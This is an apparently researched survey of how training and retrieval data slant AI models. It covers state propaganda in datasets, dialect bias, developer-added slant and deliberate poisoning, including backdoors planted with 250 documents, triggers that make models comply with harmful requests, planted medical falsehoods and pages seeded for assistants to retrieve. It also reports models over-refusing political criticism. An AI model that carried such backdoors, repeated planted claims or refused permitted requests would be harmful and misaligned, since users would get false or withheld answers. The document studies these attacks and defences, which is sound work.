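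Text can also lean one way without government involvement. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from six open training sets and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning ones. They also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with those of models trained on these sets. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, each correlation rests on only eight issues and does not establish that the documents caused the models' positions.

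### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six studies of government influence. The researchers started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for wording from these official texts in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training set made from copies of public web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an official article to suggest copying.

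About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. The share for football and the weather was close to the average. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had spread to other parts of the web.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, says that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a training set as Chinese Wikipedia. This overstates the difference, because it compares copies of official wording on any site with pages on Wikipedia's site only. When the team searched for copies of Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state-produced news was 12 times as common.

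Developers keep the contents of commercial training sets secret, so the team tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the official articles and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The official wording was almost certainly in their training data, though some of it may have come from pages that quoted it to criticise it.

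The next study tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. The team took Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, and ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's Chinese-language answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers; 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy, while the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages called it an autocracy.

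This experiment is the paper's only direct causal evidence. It probably overstates the effect on commercial models, because text that comes last in training tends to have the most influence, and commercial developers mix official articles with other text. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

If official text influences commercial models too, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, after translation so that they could not tell which language each answer came from. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for other questions. When AI models were the judges, the figure for China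 ranged from 68.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent with Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi and the Communist Party gave similar results. In a sample of political requests sent to ChatGPT in Chinese, half asked for help writing school essays or documents for work. Some of that writing presumably ends up online, where it can become training data for later models.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often a model's answer in the local language was more favourable to those in power than its answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the local one was slightly more critical.

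The comparisons between languages are correlational. People who write in Vietnamese may sincerely think better of Vietnam's government than foreigners who write in English, and countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so a generally warmer tone in those languages can't explain it. Sincere patriotism still could. English is not a neutral standard, so the gap does not show which answer is more accurate. State control remains the most plausible main explanation, because official wording is common in the data, models have memorised some of it, and training on it has the expected effect.

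All the models in the paper were out of date when it appeared, so the team repeated most of the tests on newer ones. According to *Model Audit*, part of the paper's companion website, all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still answered more favourably in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The team left out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8 per cent of Gemini's questions about China and five other countries.

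*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete more of the official phrases than older ones. Part of that increase may come from a change of method, since the team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

### State media across the web

Many other governments also publish news. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large open collection of training text. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and used an existing database to separate editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

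This looks like a surge of propaganda. However, multiplying these percentages by state media's share of all English pages gives a different picture.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Between these two years the controlled outlets' share barely grew, while the independent outlets almost disappeared. Controlled outlets more than doubled their pages in 2016, but from late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Publishers have good reason to block them if AI companies take their work without paying, but a larger share of the news used to train models then comes from outlets that allow crawling.

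The choice of labels affects the exact figures. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and that classification had just moved the US agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media supply about a fifth of 1 per cent of English pages, so they probably have little effect on most answers in English. Their share of news pages must be higher, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it. State media matter much more in some smaller languages, supplying 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in the collection, 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. They also supply 7.7 per cent of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of those come from independent outlets.

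For Chinese the figure is 0.2 per cent, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared.

State media can also influence an answer through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about which country owns disputed territories such as Crimea, and let them consult state media articles before answering. When a model read only state media from the country whose language the question used, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners.

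Drawing on the media of every country that claims a territory made the answers more consistent across languages, but such a pool can still be very uneven. In the part of the collection the researchers examined most closely, Russia's controlled outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukraine's had 4,066.

With state media as input, the models agreed less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and more in 2. The paper uses this agreement as a measure of accuracy, which is debatable for contested borders. The four models date from 2024. A search engine would rarely return only one government's outlets, so the experiment is most realistic for languages with few other sources.

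### Prejudice against a dialect

Models can also pick up prejudices that are common in ordinary writing. African American English is a dialect with consistent grammatical rules, but many Americans look down on it, and the training data includes text they wrote.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like. The models attached more negative traits to writers of African American English, suggested less prestigious jobs for them and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Yet when the researchers mentioned race openly, the models described Black people in comparatively positive terms. Neither making the models larger nor training them on human ratings solved the problem.

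Newer models show the same prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 35 pairs of short texts that had the same content in the two dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. This is weak evidence of prejudice, because many people use "professional" to mean standard English. The models' judgements about the writer are harder to defend. All 19 were less likely to call the writer of the African American English version hireable, by an average of 31 percentage points, and 16 were less likely to call that writer intelligent.

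The hiring result was reversed for names. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with White-associated names and otherwise identical descriptions. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors usually look for and left one that is harder to notice. If so, most of the experiments with matched CVs described earlier would miss the remaining bias, because they changed only a name. Few people write job applications in dialect, so the effect of this bias may be larger where people write informally. For example, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call messages in African American English toxic, which could matter if a website uses a model to moderate comments.

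Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The bias grew when a model was given both versions together, as it would be when ranking candidates. Training models to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits when a model rated one tweet at a time, but did not work reliably for pairs.

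Later stages of training may strengthen the prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, often give lower scores to text in African American English. These results all come from laboratory studies, and none measures how often the prejudice loses someone a job or gets a comment deleted. There is some evidence of a milder harm. Language models silently "correct" African American English, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites a study in which Black users found this hurtful.

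### Slant that developers and governments add

A developer can also deliberately slant a model after training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Such a change can affect every user at once, but the developer can undo it without retraining the model.

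Developers in China must keep their products in line with state propaganda and censorship, according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project also got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe its internal guidelines. This is weaker evidence, since chatbots sometimes make up such descriptions.

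Comparing a model's answers across languages can help separate slant that comes from its training text from slant that comes from its developer's rules. Slant from the training text should be strongest in the language of that text, whereas a developer's rules can apply in every language. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small gap between its Chinese and English answers about China, because the English ones are already very favourable. *Model Audit* puts its odds of giving the more pro-China answer at about 40 times those of the average model. This suggests that the developer's choices played a large part, although DeepSeek may also use more Chinese text than American companies do.

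American models sometimes apply other governments' restrictions too, apparently without anyone asking them to. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, ran tests from Australia in which it asked ten models for political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Thailand, and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump.

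The cause of these refusals is unclear. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. This caution could come from its training text or from later training to avoid helping with anything illegal. Developers can evidently avoid the problem, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any of the requests.

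### Filtering out propaganda

Some developers try to remove propaganda before training. The Latvian company Tilde did so for TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company first excluded websites on lists of known propaganda outlets, many of which are banned in the EU. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the developers sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they used and deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

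Lists of websites would also have missed most of the official wording in Waight and colleagues' Chinese data, because that wording had spread to other sites.

The objection to filtering is that it imposes a viewpoint of its own. Tilde's method deletes documents by subject, whatever they argue. It would remove a Russian exile's article against the war along with the Kremlin's articles in favour of it, and gay Russians' accounts of their lives along with attacks on them. The model then learns about these subjects mostly from text in other languages. Many Europeans would probably prefer the result, but it is still a choice of perspective. It is also unclear whether the filter made the model's answers more accurate, because the paper's five benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge.

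Filters without a political purpose can have similar effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that developers' filters for training text disproportionately remove African American English.

Unfiltered training data are not neutral either, because censors have already limited what people could publish. Ceron and colleagues consider real political neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. They argue that developers should instead document what their training data contain, so that others can trace a model's positions back to the data.

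Removing duplicates requires less political judgement, and it reduces the advantage of a government that publishes the same article in hundreds of places. Removing repeats across Li and colleagues' whole collection cuts it from 118 million articles to 58 million. But this misses official passages inside otherwise different pages. CulturaX still contained the 3.1 million matches after deduplication. Developers could also pay independent publishers for access, which would add missing text without requiring anyone to decide which views to delete.

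## Training data poisoned on purpose

Someone who poisons training data is trying to change the model. Propaganda differs in that governments write it mainly for human readers, and much of it ends up in language models as a side effect.

### Aims and points of entry

The crudest aim is to make a model worse in general, for example by getting its developer to train it on broken computer code. A more precise attacker plants one falsehood, such as a claim that a safe vaccine is dangerous, and leaves the model otherwise intact. Other attackers want a backdoor activated by a phrase, which could be one that only they know or one that ordinary users type without knowing what it does.

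The web is the most open point of entry, since developers copy billions of pages that anyone may have written. Many developers also use the same public datasets, so one altered file can reach several models. Contractors could also poison the data, because they write and rate many of the examples that developers use after the basic training on web text. If a system keeps learning from user feedback, attackers can use that too. Spammers, for instance, have tried to mislead email filters by marking their own messages as legitimate.

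### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

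The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran every setup three times, producing 72 models.

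The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test it, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text it produced. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so it is higher for gibberish than for sensible text. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The attack also worked every time with 500 documents but failed with 100.

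The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, but 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the largest. If poisoning required the same share of the training data in every model, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to poison the largest.

One likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger. Adding more ordinary text makes the poisoned documents rarer but does not contradict them, and larger models also learn from fewer examples. The number 250 is not fixed, though. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* tested similar backdoors and found that sensitivity to poison depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed.

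The result also may not apply directly to commercial chatbots. Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Models of 13 billion weights are small by today's standards, and the team did not give them the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Earlier research on whether backdoors survive that training is inconclusive.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data. They had only three mixtures, too few to explain why the rates differed.

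They also poisoned the later training of two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. Complying with harmful requests is more dangerous than producing gibberish, but developers control this training data much more closely than they control the web.

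Less is known about how poisoning affects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies of poisoned web data tested only what chatbots write. An agent triggered to take a harmful action could do far more damage than a chatbot that produced nonsense.

### False medical facts

A planted falsehood differs from a backdoor in that the rest of the training data may contradict it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied planted falsehoods using The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication that The Pile mentions more than 14 million times. They had GPT-3.5 write false articles, replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant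 text in one field with them, and trained models on the result. These models made more errors on the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The team then reduced the amount of misinformation to find out how little was enough to cause harm. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The 2,000 articles this required cost $5 to generate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the increase was in answers to adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers, so it may not apply to ordinary patients' questions. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers at this level of poisoning contained incorrect information,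 but unpoisoned models also make mistakes, so that figure alone doesn't show how many errors the poisoning caused.

The failure to detect the small increase is more worrying than the increase itself. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would have had no warning. TechSpot also reports that neither better prompts nor later training repaired the damage.

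Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker needs to poison the same share of the data. Souly and colleagues' result might suggest that 2,000 articles would still be enough, but ordinary text did not teach their models a different response to the trigger. A larger dataset will usually also contain more correct information about vaccines, so the poisoned share may well matter when the attacker wants the model to learn falsehoods.

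The team altered copies of The Pile and trained its own models on them. Some accounts wrongly describe the experiment as an attack on commercial models. NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, writes that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. No patient received advice from the team's models, so this is laboratory evidence.

The team proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in the database. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, and about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. The check works whether a falsehood came from an attacker, a mistake on a web page or the model itself. But it depends on the database being up to date, and it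 could wrongly flag a correct answer about a new treatment.

### From false answers to wrong decisions

Most poisoning experiments count false answers, not harmful decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured both in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight existing models further on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. They trained others on the same text with the correct capitals. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time.

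The models then played a guessing game. A board showed eight cities, and a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule then chose the city that best fitted the answers. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the correctly trained ones.

The rule can correct one wrong answer, which probably explains part of the difference. But even on individual questions that distinguished between the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model's answers matched the false one only 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for clean models. It had apparently learned to repeat the false statement without learning everything that follows from it.

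Counting false capitals also misses some of the damage. Every poisoned model chose the right city less often. Gemma 2 9B was the worst affected, with its share of right choices falling from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent, mostly because wrong cities other than the false capital were chosen. Some models also passed the direct test but still went wrong in the game. With half the dose, the smallest model preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases on the direct test, yet those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

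Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers about the fires that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The effect varied a lot between runs, and the posts made up 1.76 per cent of the extra training text, well over a thousand times Alber and colleagues' lowest dose. The experiment shows that a model can absorb false claims from such posts, but a handful on the web would probably have much less effect.

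### How much poison gets through

Sceptics argue that all these experiments give the attacker access to the training data, which real attackers rarely have. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, point out that researchers usually assume this access without justifying it. Large developers keep their data secret and clean web text thoroughly, and their own staff supervise the examples used for later training. Even if poisoned data gets in, the attacker has no control over what the developer does next, and later training may dilute or overwrite the poison's effects.

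Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested part of this argument by estimating how much text planted in website comments would reach a training set. They worked on saved copies of web pages and did not post anything on real sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. When they replaced comments with planted text, 71.9 per cent of it survived the program that extracts text from a page, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. The chance of success for a page picked at random is therefore

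0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most of those pages have no comments section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. The estimate doesn't account for comments that spam filters and moderators would block.

Graf and colleagues conclude that the attack is feasible because Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents. However, the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. It is far from clear that 250 comments would create a backdoor. The method also doesn't work everywhere, and text in automated advertisements, for instance, never reached the training data.

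The study's second half partly supports the sceptics. The researchers trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. These are the results for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights.

| Poisoned share of training text | Increase before later training | Increase after later training |
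|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Later training removed most of the effect, even though the new training data contained nothing about the companies. The remaining two or three points could be chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect at the highest dose. If the share kept continues to fall as models get larger, commercial models, which are far larger, would keep very little of the effect.

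That conflicts with Alber and colleagues' finding that later training did not help. The two teams used different models, tests and amounts of poisoned data, and a bias toward Boeing may be easier to remove than false information about vaccines. Nobody has yet tested both under the same conditions.

He and colleagues' argument about access is strong when the attacker is an outsider trying to poison a leading company's model. It is weaker for a small developer that uses public datasets without much checking, or for a language with little text online, where the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share. It also does not cover insiders. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, note that radiology technicians and records staff add to hospital data as part of their jobs. Their review of 41 studies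 suggests that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a system. But the review's eight attacks on hospitals are hypothetical, and its estimate that detection would often take 6 to 12 months is not based on real cases.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Trolls got it to post offensive messages, and the company shut it down after 16 hours. This was live manipulation, since people were talking to the chatbot directly and some of its posts repeated what users had told it to say, although *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats it as data poisoning. Tay shows that strangers will exploit a system that learns from them, but not that anyone can plant a behaviour in a modern model months before its release.

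Outsiders could also tamper with shared datasets, as a team led by Nicholas Carlini showed. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so someone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. The team also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text in the copies that developers use. The team did not use these weaknesses to poison anyone's model.

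Some artists poison their own work to protect it. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes slight changes to a picture so that a model trained on many such pictures learns, for example, to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. Its makers want to make it costly for companies to use pictures without permission. Nightshade has worked in experiments, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial image generator.

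In 2026 protest poisoning became more organised. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that asks website owners to serve faulty computer code to AI companies' crawlers. The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Landymore writes that it is unclear how many sites will join or whether developers can easily filter out the code.

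A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that President Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary draws on retrieved web pages, so this does not show that the groups have changed any model's training.

None of these cases shows that poisoned training data changed a language model in public use. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because developers keep their data secret and a good backdoor stays hidden. But the protest groups want publicity and would presumably announce a success. If they succeeded, some of the harm would fall on the models' users, such as a programmer whose assistant starts suggesting faulty code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns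 of "a huge risk of collateral damage".

### Defences

Developers can try to keep poison out of the data, limit its effect during training, or look for it in the finished model.

Developers can keep poisoned data out more easily if they record where each document came from and when they copied it. These records let them remove everything from a source that later turns out to be bad, though the model may still need retraining. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to find text that appeared later. Removing all comments would be simpler but would also remove a lot of informal writing by ordinary people.

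Filtering does not have to be perfect. Suppose a training set has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter that catches 60 per cent of the poisoned documents leaves 100, and an attack with that many failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the filter also wrongly removes 0.1 per cent of the clean documents, the developer loses 260,000 of them, which hardly matters. A false alarm does much less harm here than in a welfare fraud investigation. But the attacker can respond by planting more documents or making them look more ordinary. Some developers have a program rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

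Screening each document for harmful content has limits too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave badly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can sometimes make poison more effective, so a developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may miss the danger.

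A backdoor in a finished model is difficult to find if nobody knows the trigger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 million billion possible three-token triggers. Testers also can't count on a similar phrase to reveal the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues' German backdoor rarely responded to phrases that resembled its trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that instead look for signs of poisoning inside the model. These methods require access to the model's weights, which a hospital or employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

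A customer without that access can still compare the answers of several models. Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals run models from different vendors side by side and ask clinicians to investigate when the answers differ. Nobody has validated this in practice, and running several models could be expensive. The comparison would also miss any falsehood that all the models had learned from the same web pages.

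## False content planted for AI assistants to find

Attackers who target retrieval rather than training may only need to publish a page or post a comment, and they do not have to wait for a new model to be trained.

### How a planted page becomes an answer

When a question concerns recent events or a subject its training did not cover, an assistant with web access sends one or more queries to a search engine. The search engine returns a list of pages, usually with a short extract from each. The assistant reads some of them and writes a single answer, often with a few links. An attacker therefore needs a page that the search engine returns and the assistant picks. On popular subjects the planted page competes with thousands of others, but in a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist, it may be the only one that fits the question.

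*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented food supplement, Ulvexa. A fraudster praises it in a parents' forum and urges others to look it up. A parent who asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe for children gets a clear answer drawn from the fraudster's own pages. An ordinary search would at least have shown the parent a list of blogs and forums with no health authority among them.

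Links to sources help only if the sources support the answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search tool on the discussion site Reddit, found claims that did not appear in the comments the tool cited for them. The audit's two checking methods gave different estimates of how often this happens.

Attackers can also plant false content in an assistant's stored memory. Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. A false entry affects only that user, but it can influence answers to many later questions.

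### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods in the hope that developers would train on them or chatbots would find them in searches.

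Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site, but only four did both.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard took 15 false claims and phrased each as an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. If most of the requests to spread a claim succeeded, they would account for most of NewsGuard's 33 per cent. But a chatbot that writes a false article on request might well do so even if the Pravda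 network did not exist.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's scoring, saying that it mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules. Their own figure of 5 per cent rises only to 12 per cent (51 of 416 answers) if every link to a Pravda site counts as a failure, even when the answer warned about the claim. Leaving out their three easiest questions, about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, would raise the 5 per cent to 6.6 per cent at most.

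The choice of chatbots affects the results too. NewsGuard tested ten, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four, which differed widely. Copilot linked to Pravda sites in 27 per cent of its answers, Grok in 6 per cent, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none. Gemini nevertheless gave 14 of the 21 false answers. An average across such different chatbots depends heavily on which ones a team includes, and replacing one or two questions can change an average over 13 a lot.

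The teams also disagree about the cause. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, 20 of the 34 links appeared in answers to five questions based on very specific claims from Pravda sites, and the other 14 in answers to five of NewsGuard's questions. The three questions on well-covered subjects produced no links. Alyukov's team concludes that chatbots cite the network because they find nothing better, not because Russia has successfully groomed them.

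That evidence fits both explanations, since flooding the web should work best on subjects that no reliable page covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the same subjects. This is a reasonable argument about the network's intentions, but a network that publishes enough material will fill some voids without aiming at them, and users get the same answer whether or not the network targeted the void.

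Data voids explain the Pravda links better than they explain the false answers, because 17 of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link as support. Those falsehoods could have come from other websites or training data, or the model could have made them up, and the audit cannot show which. How often real users ask such narrow questions is also unclear, because the companies that have the figures do not publish them.

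Developers have since replaced the models tested in both audits, but people are still planting political content. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. Researchers think its operators want chatbots to favour certain candidates. The sites are evidence of an attempt, but they do not show that any chatbot's answers changed, let alone anyone's vote.

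### Invented topics on the live web

Guerra and colleagues tested newer assistants by creating 56 data voids of their own and publishing one page to fill each. The topics were harmless inventions, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" (spaces with sensors and tracking switched off) and the claim that small aircraft are always red, which the page tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. In 31 per cent of the 504 answers collected 25 days after publication, the assistant used the planted page's content or at least listed the page as a source.

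Success depended mainly on where the page was.

| Site hosting the planted page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

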